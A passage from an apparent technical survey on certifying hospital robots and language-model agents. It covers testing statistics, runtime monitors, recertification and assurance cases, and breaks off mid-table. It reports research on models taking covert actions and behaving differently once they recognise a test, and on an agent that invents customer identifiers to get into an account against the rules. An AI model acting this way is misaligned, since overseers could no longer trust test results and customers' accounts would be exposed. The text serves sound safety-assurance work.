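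The steps within one run of a language-model agent are never independent because, as Bensalem and colleagues point out, each step depends on the text that came before it. They suggest statistical methods that tolerate this dependence, but add that nobody has yet extended these to agents with several layers of safety checks. They also worry that the same instruction can produce different plans, but this variation alone doesn't make trials dependent, since coin tosses also vary and are independent. A tester can avoid much of the difficulty by counting the whole run as one trial and erasing the agent's memory before the next. This isn't realistic if the agent will keep its memory between runs once deployed. For example, a robot that wrongly notes that a lift is broken may then fail on many deliveries in a row.

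Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the conservative method to such clusters. They found that success in testing can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence. An invented example shows how. The assessor considers two possibilities:

- With 99% probability, Robot A is acceptable and fails independently on 1 run in 1,000.
- With 1% probability, it fails on 1 run in 10 overall, but in blocks that average 10,000 runs, perhaps because building work changes the light in the corridor for months.

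After 1,000 runs without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the robot is acceptable falls slightly to 97.6%, and after 10,000 it falls to 0.6%. An acceptable robot would almost certainly have failed at least once by then, whereas the bad robot could easily have completed all 10,000 runs between two blocks of failures. If exactly one of the 10,000 runs fails, in the middle of the test, confidence rises to over 99.9%, because a bad robot rarely has an isolated failure. Salako and Zhao likewise found cases where seeing some failures justifies more confidence than seeing none.

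The example is extreme because it leaves out the possibility that the robot almost never fails. An assessor who could justify giving that possibility a reasonable probability would gain confidence from the 10,000 successes. Salako and Zhao therefore advise assessors to work out, before paying for a test, how much prior confidence they need, because with too little the test is futile. They also found that wrongly assuming independence is sometimes harmless.

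### Situations missing from the tests

Suppose a fire alarm sounds during one delivery in 10,000. A test of 2,995 realistic deliveries has a 74% chance of including no alarms, so Robot A could block the escape route during every alarm and still pass. No hospital would accept such a robot, even though its overall failure rate would be within the limit of 1 in 1,000.

The tester can stage the rare situation separately, which takes far fewer runs than waiting for it to occur naturally. If Robot A behaves correctly in 299 independent fire drills, its failure rate during alarms is below 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. Alarms affect one delivery in 10,000, so they would add at most one failure per million deliveries.

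This works only for situations that somebody has thought of and can stage realistically. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also warn that engineers have no method for converting a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. The old figure no longer applies if the hospital lends Robot A to a children's ward or if the developer changes the software.

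### Agents that recognise a test

A test is useful only if the agent behaves in it as it would in use. A BDI agent could behave differently if a developer wrote a plan that applied only during tests, but an inspector could find it in the agent's plan library. A language model may detect from a task's wording that it is being evaluated, even if no developer intended this.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information from the user. They then tested the models in more than 180 artificial environments that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

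However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the task might be a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning to make a model more aware of being evaluated, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less aware, it took more. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests. The percentages are also not failure rates for ordinary use, because the researchers designed the environments to provoke covert actions. Both models are now old.

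A failure-free test can be much less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and never fails those. Only about 300 of 2,995 runs would then show how it normally behaves, so passing them all supports a claimed failure rate of at most 1 in 100, rather than 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the results can't support any claim about its normal failure rate, however many runs there are.

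A tester rarely knows how many tests the model recognises as tests. Searching its written reasoning for mentions of a test gives only a rough indication, because the model may recognise one without writing that down. Building the tests from recordings of real deliveries, with the same wording, delays and interruptions, can help make them harder to recognise. The tester can also mix recorded and invented tasks and compare the failure rates. If the agent fails more often on recorded tasks than on invented ones of similar difficulty, the results from the invented tasks are probably too optimistic.

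## Monitoring in operation and recertifying after a change

Tests before deployment cover only a sample of runs, and an agent may behave differently once the tests are over. A runtime monitor checks runs as they happen. It needs a written rule and a stream of events but no plan library, so it works for both BDI and language-model agents.

### Turning a rule into a monitor

To build a monitor for the corridor rule, G ¬(inA ∧ inB), an engineer lists the events that matter (each robot entering or leaving) and the situations the monitor has to tell apart, then writes down how each event changes the situation. The result is a small state machine, which standard tools can also generate from the formula.

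| Current state | A enters | A leaves | B enters | B leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | A inside | Fault | B inside | Fault |
| A inside | Fault | Empty | Violation | Fault |
| B inside | Violation | Fault | Fault | Empty |

If A enters, A leaves, B enters and A enters again, the machine moves from "Empty" to "A inside", back to "Empty", then to "B inside" and "Violation". "Fault" marks events that are impossible if the earlier records are right, such as a robot leaving a corridor recorded as empty. A sensor must have missed something, so the monitor should treat the corridor as occupied until somebody has checked it. The events should come from a separate sensor, such as a light beam at each entrance, because a monitor that relies on the robot's own estimate of its position will repeat any error in that estimate.

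This monitor can only warn, because both robots are already in the corridor by the time it reports a violation. To prevent violations, it has to receive requests to enter and deny Robot A's request when the state is "B inside". It then does the same job as the lock described earlier.

Blocking a command is not enough for a robot that is already moving. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller drives the machine until a monitor detects that the machine is close to a limit. A simple, verified controller then takes over, which for Robot A could be a program that brakes and holds still. Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre per second, brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared and takes 0.2 seconds to switch controllers. It covers 0.2 metres before braking and 1² ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 1 metre while braking, so the monitor has to act at least 1.2 metres before the entrance. The engineers also have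 to check that stopping is safe wherever the switch might happen, because a robot that stops in a fire door is a hazard.

A monitor needs a countdown to check a rule with a deadline. Suppose a robot that enters the corridor must leave within five minutes, and the monitor checks once a minute. When the robot enters, the monitor starts the count at five. Each minute, it returns to its idle state if the robot has left, and otherwise subtracts one. If the count reaches zero, the robot has broken the rule.

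*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) defines a similar machine for traffic laws, but it makes a further check at zero and so reports a violation one step later. A response that is one step late therefore passes. This hardly matters for a deadline of 100 steps, but one of the paper's rules requires a car close to a red light to stop within two steps (0.2 seconds), and the machine allows three. A certifier can catch such errors by testing the monitor on a few short runs with known answers, including one that just misses the deadline.

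### What a monitor can never settle

A monitor has only the events so far, and some rules depend on everything that happens afterwards.

| Rule | Can a finite run show that the system broke it? | Can a finite run show that the system kept it? |
|---|---|---|
| The robots are never both in the corridor | Yes | No |
| Robot A eventually delivers this load | No | Yes |
| Robot A eventually delivers every load it receives | No | No |
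| Robot A delivers every load within 30 minutes | Yes | No |

Ten years without a meeting in the corridor do not prove that the robots will never meet. The third rule is even harder to monitor, because a monitor could never determine whether it had been kept or broken. A late load may still arrive, and a robot that has delivered every load so far may fail to deliver the next. If the rule set a deadline for each delivery, a monitor could detect violations.

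One run also isn't enough to determine what a robot could have done. If Robot B fails to deliver, its record doesn't show whether it had a strategy that would have worked.

Monitors that check one action at a time can also permit an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. For example, Robot A obeys the corridor rule when it enters an empty corridor with an almost flat battery, but it may then stall and break the five-minute rule. Dantas and colleagues point out that a monitor can't assess actions that the language model has not yet generated.

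### Monitoring messages between BDI agents

In *RV4JaCa*, Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues (2022) built a monitor for groups of BDI agents that run on the JaCaMo platform.

1. A small program, the sniffer, copies every message between agents.
2. A second component converts each message to a standard format and sends it to the monitor, which is a separate service.
3. The monitor compares the message with a written protocol and reports whether the message breaks it.
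4. If it does, the component adds a belief to a special Monitor agent, which warns the agents involved.

The protocol can contain variables. A pattern such as "sender X, receiver Y" matches the first message, and that match fixes X and Y for the messages that follow. A hospital could use this to write the corridor's turn-taking contract as one rule that covers any pair of robots. After X tells Y "the corridor is yours", the next such message must go from Y to X.

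Engelmann and colleagues demonstrated the monitor on a system in which staff chat with an assistant agent that helps them allocate hospital beds. One rule was that the user should not change the subject while the agents were checking a proposed allocation. The developers could have built this rule into every agent, but a separate monitor let them keep each agent's plans focused on its own task.

The source code is public, so a certifier can inspect the monitor as well as the agents. But the monitor only warns, and the developer still has to write a recovery plan for each application. It also checks only the messages the agents send one another, so it would miss a robot that sends all the right messages and then drives into an occupied corridor.

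### Monitoring language-model agents

AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules about what a language-model agent may do. Each rule has a trigger, some conditions to check and a response. A rule for Robot A could trigger whenever the model calls the command to enter the corridor, check whether the lock has given permission, and cancel the command if it has not.

Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code. It also eliminated all hazardous actions by agents that control a physical or simulated body, and achieved full compliance in autonomous driving tests. Checking a rule took milliseconds. These results are strong for hazards covered by a rule, but a hazard that nobody thought of triggers no rule. Wang and Wei add that writing rules for each new task takes a lot of expert knowledge, and that rules written by a language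 model may be incomplete or wrong.

Wang and Wei designed ProbGuard to predict violations so that it can act earlier. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on.

1. An expert chooses the yes/no facts that matter: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination is a state.
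2. The developers record the robot's runs and count how often each state follows each other state. In the example, 31 of the 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to the stove being on, or about 17%.
3. They add one to the count of every transition that is physically possible, so that an event missing from the recordings does not get a probability of zero. If three transitions are possible from this state, one that never occurred gets 1 ÷ 187, or about 0.5%.
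4. A probabilistic model checker calculates the chance of staying safe from each state.
5. While the robot works, the monitor looks up the current state. If the chance of staying safe is below a threshold, it either stops the robot or adds a warning to the model's prompt.

For instance, if the threshold is 90% and a robot about to leave the kitchen has an 86% chance of staying safe, it gets a warning that identifies the rule and the risky step. The warning is only text, so the model can ignore it.

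Wang and Wei tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a model that is now old.

| Response, and threshold for staying safe | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the model, 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the robot, 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the robot, 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the robot, 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the robot, 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |

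The warnings reduced unsafe behaviour from 40.63% to 14.07%, which is the 65.37% reduction that Dantas and colleagues quote in their survey. With warnings, the robot completed 47.74% of its tasks. The survey's completion rate of 80.4% is this figure as a proportion of the unmonitored robot's rate. Warning the model was better than stopping the robot at the 30% or 50% threshold, since it left less unsafe behaviour with a similar or higher completion rate. But about one task in seven was still unsafe, too many for use in a hospital.

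The accuracy of the predictions depends on the recordings and the choice of facts. Wang and Wei recorded 30 runs per task, but their analysis suggests that a formal guarantee for household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000. The method also assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state. If the robot is more likely to forget the stove after two interruptions, and the facts don't include interruptions, the predicted risk will be wrong.

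ProbGuard was also tested on self-driving software that does not use a language model. With a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation. But in two of the seven scenarios the warning came only 0.34 and 0.01 seconds ahead, and each check took about 0.1 seconds. A threshold of 70% gave up to 38.66 seconds' notice but raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

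### What happens after a block

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied what happens when an agent can't take a forbidden action but still has a task to finish. They used 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents changed airline bookings or retail orders. The rules required the agent to confirm the customer's identity, get explicit approval before an irreversible change, and use only identifiers from the conversation or the company's records.

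The tests used two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In one design, the model acted alone. In another, the same model also planned each step and then, as a verifier, checked each proposed action against the company's rules and sent it back for revision if it broke one. With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of forbidden actions. Yet in most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both correctly and without a violation.

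| Model and task | No verifier: completed (of which safely) | Verifier with the rules: completed (of which safely) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

The figures in brackets are percentages of all tasks. Safe success was just as low, or lower, without the verifier, although Dantas and colleagues summarise the study as showing that enforcement reduces it. In the study, blocking failed to turn unsafe successes into safe ones. The measured drawback of the verifier was extra computing, as the designs that included one used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

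Invented identifiers were the main cause. In one conversation without a verifier, the customer did not want to give personal details, so the model searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this and gave the model access to an account, and the benchmark recorded a success. GPT-OSS-20B used invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of its retail conversations. This is hard to reconcile with the 94.1% interception rate unless the verifier missed most of these identifiers. Sah and colleagues report that a verifier that only reads text struggles to tell whether an identifier is genuine.

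The models were also bad at recovering from a block. Sah and colleagues report that about 5% to 21% of blocked conversations still ended in success. More attempts would not have helped much, because in the 28 conversations where the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, it gave the same reason each time.

They propose a program that rejects any identifier that did not appear earlier in the company's records for that conversation. A hospital could use a similar rule for Robot A's medicine drawer, unlocking it only for a patient whose wristband the robot has scanned during that delivery. An ordinary program can check either rule reliably without judging what the model meant.

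A monitor can block actions without reducing the number of completed tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which makes the model generate a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the measure of useful work from 66.1% to 70.6%. A certifier should therefore check what the agent does after a block, as well as how many actions the monitor blocks.

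None of these numbers belongs in a certificate for another system. Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for the nine main claims in their survey, starting each at "High" and subtracting a level for each of four kinds of weakness, such as a narrow setting or a single supporting study. Seven claims ended at "Very Low", including those about predictive warnings and the overhead of enforcement. This rating means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The claims may still be true, and invented identifiers are well worth testing for in any agent that handles accounts or patients.

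### What to redo after a change

A certificate covers a particular version of a system. When the developer changes something, repeating all the work would be safe but wasteful, and repeating none of it would leave the certificate describing a system that no longer exists. A practical procedure is:

1. Keep the old version, so that the hospital can return to it.
2. Describe the change, including any inputs, outputs or operating conditions that it affects.
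3. For each piece of evidence, list what it assumed. Keep the evidence only if all of that is still true.
4. Redo the rest, starting with the proofs, because they are usually quicker than the tests.
5. Give the certifier the new results and the revised argument before the new version goes into use.

The table applies the third step to Robot A. The changes are a new goal of collecting used linen, an edit to the Corridor plan, new weights for the neural network that detects people, and a new robot from another company.

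| Change | Proofs | Tests | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goal | Keep those about the lock. Redo those about Robot A's choices, because the new plans can interrupt the old ones | Keep scanner tests for the same places and conditions. Redo failure-rate tests, because the mix of tasks is different | Redo the list of hazards, which now includes infection from linen |
| Edited plan | Keep those about the lock. Redo those about Robot A's choices, including its contract with other robots | Keep scanner tests. Redo branch coverage and failure-rate tests | Keep the list of hazards if the plan uses no new places or equipment |
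| New learned weights | Keep those about plans and the lock, if the network supplies the same beliefs | Redo tests of the network and of the whole robot | Redo any that rely on the old network's record |
| New partner agent | Keep those about Robot A alone, if the partner sends no new kinds of message. Check the partner's contract, and redo group proofs that do not cover it | Keep tests of Robot A alone. Redo joint tests | Redo those about shared faults, hidden communication and responsibility |

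Even an apparently harmless edit can invalidate a lot of evidence, as adding a third plan did in the path-counting example. Changing a language model's prompt is more like changing its weights than editing a plan, because nobody can prove which decisions will stay the same. If the hospital uses a predictive monitor like ProbGuard, the developers also have to record new runs, because the monitor's probabilities describe the robot before the change.

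Organising the requirements by subject can reduce the work of recertification. Dantas and colleagues describe two systems, AgentVerify and AgentProof, that separately check groups of properties, such as those about memory, tool use and human approval. After a change to one group, the developer can recheck only that group. This is safe only if the change doesn't affect the others.

In practice, new network weights take the longest to recertify. The 75-day failure-rate test described earlier would have to restart after each update, so a company that updated its network every month would never finish testing one version in the hospital before the next arrived.

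### Moving part of certification to run time

One response is to leave some checks until the system is running. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, observes that traditional certification requires the software, its surroundings and all the evidence to be available in their final form. Many modern systems have no final form before use, because their owners choose components when they install or start the software, and some systems create new functions while they run.

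Rushby proposes basing certification on an assurance case rather than on compliance with a standard, with runtime monitors supplying some of the evidence. For the hospital, the certifier could approve in advance the argument that Robot A can share the corridor with any robot that has a valid contract and responds to the lock within one second. When a new robot arrives, software only has to check the contract, measure the response time, and admit or reject the robot.

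*How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?* (2008), another paper by Rushby, applies the idea to aircraft software that tries to prevent a loss of control. Such software has to work in rare situations that its designers did not foresee, without creating new faults at other times. Rushby argues that if the software adapts during the flight, some of the verification should happen then too, which he calls "just-in-time certification". Both papers outline proposed frameworks, without evidence that a regulator would accept the result.

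Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, proposed a more detailed design in 2018. By "self-certification" they mean that a system checks whether it is still within the limits of its certificate. They do not expect it to issue itself a new one. A BDI agent makes the decisions, using four models:

- The safety model contains the limits and assumptions from the original certification.
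- The self model describes the system's parts and how each should behave.
- The task model lists what the system has to do.
- The interaction model states what it has to tell people, and how.

Suppose the self model includes a sensor's normal rate of 20 readings a second. If the rate drops to 10, the agent can infer that the sensor is faulty and stop relying on it. A sensor that sends wrong readings at the right rate is harder to detect, unless the self model also describes what plausible readings look like.

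Their main example is an unmanned aircraft that must report its status to the ground at least once a second. In the self model, the antenna is working if and only if the aircraft can both send and receive. When the aircraft's health checks find damage to the antenna, a monitor infers that the aircraft can't send and warns the agent that it has broken the reporting rule. This doesn't strictly follow, because a faulty antenna might only have stopped receiving. The agent then considers this possibility. If the aircraft can still send, it can carry on. Otherwise, the agent looks for another way to communicate and, if there is none, makes an emergency landing.

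Fisher and colleagues had not built this system. They expected engineers to write the first monitors by hand, because extracting them automatically from long, informal safety documents would be too difficult. The safety model also contains only the assumptions written down in those documents, so the system can leave its certified limits without detecting it after a change that nobody considered.

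### Agents that revise their own plans

A self-certifying system detects that something has changed, but it may also need new plans. *Reconfigurable Autonomy* (Dennis, 2018) collects design notes from an earlier project in which a BDI agent could take plans from planning software as well as from human programmers. The agent would choose among the plans but not write any. One open question in the notes concerns a vehicle with a flat tyre. Software might compensate by changing the description of how the vehicle moves, without identifying the flat tyre. The vehicle may then drive correctly while its human operators and other parts of the system have incorrect information about its condition.

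*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to revise plans while keeping them verifiable. Each action's description lists its preconditions and postconditions.

1. The agent compares the result of each action with its description.
2. An action that fails once may just need another attempt. One that keeps failing becomes "suspect" and then "deprecated".
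3. The agent looks for another action with the same result. If there is none, it uses machine learning to write a new description.
4. Planning software puts the replacement into the plan.
5. AJPF checks the new plan against the safety requirements before the agent uses it.

For example, a Mars rover whose usual route is blocked might replace it with a longer one and update the time and energy that the journey needs.

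In 2020, AJPF could already check the agents, and earlier work by Cardoso and colleagues had produced software that replaced faulty actions. The means of detecting persistent failures, the agent's model of itself and the learning of new descriptions were still only planned. Stringer and colleagues warn that the approach may not suit machines such as drones, for which learning from failure is dangerous and a controlled stop is safer.

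They leave open when an agent can skip the last step. The rule for comparing contracts suggests that a replacement action needs no new proof if it requires no more than the old one and guarantees at least as much. But the descriptions of the actions must then cover side effects. Robot A can reach the ward through the corridor or the patients' lounge, and the two routes would count as equivalent if their descriptions mentioned only the destination.

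Checking every revision on the robot may take too long. One of AJPF's satellite proofs took over an hour, and a robot carrying urgent medicine can't wait that long. It would need a verified fallback in the meantime, such as calling a porter.

### Approving changes in advance

A regulator can also approve a change before the developer makes it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does this through a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan together with the device. It has three parts:

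- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol that explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, including the results that a new version has to achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan may need a new application, and the plan can't be used to give the device a new purpose.

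A delivery robot isn't normally a medical device, but the same approach would suit Robot A's person detector. The plan could allow monthly retraining on images from the hospital, as long as each version passes a fixed test and still outputs the same beliefs. The approach would not suit the new goal of collecting linen, because that changes what the robot is for. A plan would also be hard to write for a language model that plans all the robot's actions, because the developer would have to describe in advance what an update might change.

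The plan also has to allow for repeated testing. If a company submitted 12 unacceptable versions in a year, each with up to a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. To keep the risk for the whole year at 5%, each version would need about 5,450 runs without a failure instead of 2,995. The runs should be new each time, because developers who retrain against the same test cases can produce a detector that works well only on those cases.

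## Building and challenging the assurance case

The certifier has to decide whether the proofs, error rates and monitoring records together justify letting the robots work among patients. An assurance case sets out the reasoning for that decision so that others can check it. When the case is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic elements of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. Evidence, such as a test report or a proof, establishes facts. An argument is the rule that connects evidence or lower-level claims to the claim they support. Whoever writes the case also has to state the context, which fixes what the claim covers, and the assumptions, which the argument relies on without proving.

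### A small case for the two robots

No evidence could establish that the robots will never injure anyone in the corridor, so the hospital needs a numerical claim. Suppose it requires that the robots injure someone on at most 1 in 100,000 corridor entries. The two robots make 80 entries a day between them, so this limit allows one injury in about three and a half years. The claim's context specifies the corridor, the working hours, the software versions of both robots and what counts as an injury.

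| Part of the case | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A robot fails to detect a person in the corridor on at most 1 entry in 1,000 | Scanner tests in the real corridor |
| Choice | A robot enters only if it believes the corridor is clear, and stops if it detects a person | Proofs about each robot's plans |
| Interaction | The robots are never in the corridor together, so they can't trap a person between them | A proof about the lock, and tests of the light beams at the entrances |
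| Monitoring | If a robot touches a person, its bumper monitor stops the motors in time to prevent injury at least 99 times in 100 | Physical tests with standing and sitting dummies |

The argument is that a robot can injure someone only by touching them, and will touch them only if it fails to detect them. The monitor then prevents 99 injuries in 100. Multiplying 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 100 gives 1 in 100,000, as required.

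This calculation assumes that the bumper works as well for the people the scanner misses as it did for the dummies, but a patient lying below the scanner's beam may be below the bumper too. If half of the missed people are lying down and the bumper never detects them, the robots will injure someone on about 1 entry in 2,000, or once every 25 days, even if the test reports for the scanner and the bumper are both accurate. The hospital would need a lower bumper and new tests with dummies on the floor.

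### How a reviewer attacks the case

A reviewer can start at the top and ask, at each step, whether the claim could be false even if everything below it were true. In the robots' case, "rarely injures anyone" doesn't follow from "rarely touches anyone", because a robot can injure people without driving into them. A heavy load might fall off, or someone might trip over a robot that has stopped in the dark. The author therefore has to add claims about loads and lighting.

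The reviewer then compares each piece of evidence with the claim it is supposed to support. If the company tested the scanner at midday with its own staff, the results apply to alert adults in daylight, but the hospital wants to know about patients at night. A proof about last year's plans has the same weakness if the company has edited them since.

Assumptions that nobody has written down are harder to find, but tracing one event through the machine and listing what has to work can reveal them. For the bumper to prevent an injury, its signal must reach the monitor, the monitor must cut the power, and the wheels must grip the floor. Cleaners mop hospital corridors, so the case needs either evidence that the wheels grip wet floors or a rule that keeps the robots out until the floor is dry.

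A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of a case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types by what they attack.

| Type | What it attacks | Example for the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim, by giving a reason to think it is false | Last month, Robot A ran over a visitor's foot |
| Undermining | The evidence, by giving a reason to think it is unreliable | The volunteers in the scanner tests knew when the robot was coming |
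| Undercutting | The inference, by showing that the conclusion may not follow | The bumper may fail for the same people as the scanner |

The type of doubt indicates what would resolve it. Better volunteers would make the scanner tests more reliable, but would not correct a calculation that wrongly assumes independence.

### Assurance 2.0

In most assurance cases, as *CoDefeater* (2024) points out, the lower claims support the top claim without guaranteeing it. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, whose work on runtime certification came up earlier, developed a stricter method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks authors to write deductive steps wherever they can, so that if the lower claims are true, the claim above must be true as well. It allows only five types of step, and each has conditions that the author must justify:

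- Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one, such as "do not injure anyone" with "at most 1 injury in 100,000 entries". The author has to show that the precise claim captures what people meant.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, for example when the company tests one robot and sells the hospital a second. The two robots must be the same in every way that matters.
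- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, which must cover the whole.
- Calculation works out one number from others, as in the multiplication above. The formula must be valid for these numbers.
- Evidence incorporation connects a test report or proof to the claim that it directly supports.

These conditions would have exposed both faults in the robots' case. The author would have had to justify the multiplication, which fails for patients on the floor, and the division into four parts, which omits falling loads. The case can still be wrong if someone accepts a bad justification, but the reviewer knows which steps to check.

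The author must also search for defeaters until no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the indefeasibility criterion. A defeater can itself have defeaters. Suppose a reviewer objects that Robot A can't detect a patient on the floor. The company replies that it has fitted a rubber skirt that reaches almost to the ground. The reviewer answers that cleaners take the skirt off to wash it, and the company adds a switch that stops the robot from moving without it. The exchange ends when nobody can raise another plausible doubt, though this doesn't prove that none exist.

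Some defeaters have no complete answer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to part of a published template for arguing that criminals could not misuse an AI model for serious cyberattacks. One doubt concerned the timing in the claim that incident monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day. The developer could refute the doubt, reduce it by changing the system, or accept it as a residual doubt, which is a risk that whoever approves the system knowingly takes. If the doubt is significant and the developer can't remove or reduce it, the case fails.

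Bloomfield and Rushby exclude residual doubts when they weigh the remaining evidence, and they set no general threshold for how much evidence is enough. A certifier should read the list of residual doubts before any measure of the evidence's strength, because a serious doubt would not lower that measure.

Reviewers also need a record of the doubts that the author dismissed. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording each defeater, including the reasons for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind that judgement and how badly it could damage the argument. For example, the hospital might dismiss the defeater about wet floors because cleaners mop only at night, when the robots are charging. If the robots later start working nights, reviewers can see from the recorded assumption that somebody has to reopen the question.

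The search for defeaters depends on what people think of. To make it more systematic, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) sorted real defeaters into seven broad categories that reviewers can use as a checklist. *CoDefeater* investigated whether language models can suggest defeaters that analysts have missed. This is a safer use of a language model than translating requirements, because a poor suggestion wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't add false support to the case. However, a model's failure to find more defeaters isn't evidence that none remain.

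### The York guidance

Assurance 2.0 covers how to argue an assurance case but gives developers little help with what to produce for a robot. Researchers at the University of York have written two sets of guidance on this. SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) covers a whole autonomous system, and AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers one machine-learned component.

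| What the developer produces | SACE, for Robot A as a whole | AMLAS, for the network that detects people |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A description of the operating conditions, with reasons to think it is complete | A description of the network's role in the robot |
| Requirements | Hazardous scenarios, limits on how the robot may operate, and safety requirements at each level of the design | Performance and robustness requirements, derived from the robot's safety requirements |
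| Development | Evidence that the design meets the requirements, and an analysis of hazardous failures | Data sets with a justification of their suitability, the trained model, and a log of the choices made in training |
| Verification | Evidence that the robot meets its safety requirements | Results on data kept separate from training |
| Use | A plan for what the robot does outside its operating conditions | Evidence that the network still works when installed in the robot |

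Both also require a written argument at each stage, which becomes part of the final case. A developer using them together might use SACE to derive the requirement that Robot A miss a person on at most 1 entry in 1,000, then use AMLAS to turn this into requirements for the network, such as how often it must recognise a wheelchair user in poor light.

A hospital supplier that buys a general language model from another company would struggle to follow AMLAS for that component, because it has neither the training data nor a record of the training choices. It could still use SACE for the robot, and use a lock or a small verified agent to limit what the model can do, so that the assurance case depends less on the model.

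### Using methods to check one another

A reviewer may doubt a proof because the model was too simple, or an experiment because it was too short, so engineers corroborate the results by checking the same requirement with several methods. Model checking is the most thorough, experiments are the most realistic, and simulation is in between. When the results differ, engineers investigate, because there must be an error in one of the system models, one of the written versions of the requirement or one of the tools.

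Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, tried this on a robot called BERT 2, which handed an object to a person as part of assembling a table. The robot was meant to let go only if its sensors showed that the person was looking at the object, had a hand on it and was pulling it. Webster and colleagues assumed that a factory would need at least 95% of handovers to succeed, and a research laboratory 60%.

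The methods gave different results at first. The probabilistic model checker PRISM gave a success rate of almost exactly 100%, while only 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded. The simulated robot sometimes dropped the object before reaching the person, a failure that the PRISM model did not include. Webster and colleagues then had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times. Its grip failed only three times, which showed that the simulator had exaggerated the problem.

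Next, ten volunteers each took part in ten handovers, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. In the 12 failures, the robot failed to detect the person's pull seven times, lost track of their hand three times and dropped the object twice. Webster and colleagues used these results to correct the simulator. They gave the object and the robot's joints more realistic physical properties, made the simulated person sometimes pull more gently, and made the tracking system occasionally lose the object. After these changes, 439 of 500 simulated handovers (87.8%) succeeded.

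Correcting the PRISM model took several attempts:

1. They replaced their guesses about the sensors with the measured error rates, but the result was still almost 100%. The model let each sensor try again and again until it gave the right reading, whereas the measured rates were for whole handovers.
2. They allowed one reading per sensor in each handover, and the result fell to 90.0%.
3. They added the 2% chance of dropping the object, which gave 88.2%.
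4. They added a software crash that had occurred once in the 500 simulations, which gave 88.0%.

This close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The final PRISM result is the product of the measured success rates, 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998, or 88.0%, so it had to come out close to the experiment that supplied most of them. The experiment is also imprecise, because with 88 successes in 100 tests, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 80% to 93%. That range is enough to conclude that the robot misses the factory's target and meets the laboratory's, but Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment alone would have given a similar figure. A more demanding check would use the corrected models to predict the result of a new experiment, such as one with a heavier object, before running it.

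The disagreements were more useful than the final match because they led the researchers to a missing hazard, an unrealistic simulator and a wrong assumption about how the sensors work. Running many simulations also exposed the crash, which occurred when the software that plans the arm's movements did not respond in time. If the real robot crashes as often as the simulated one, 100 experiments would have had only an 18% chance of revealing the problem.

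Webster and colleagues did not reconcile the results for their other requirements, four of which appear below.

| Requirement | Experiments: passed | Simulations: passed | PRISM |
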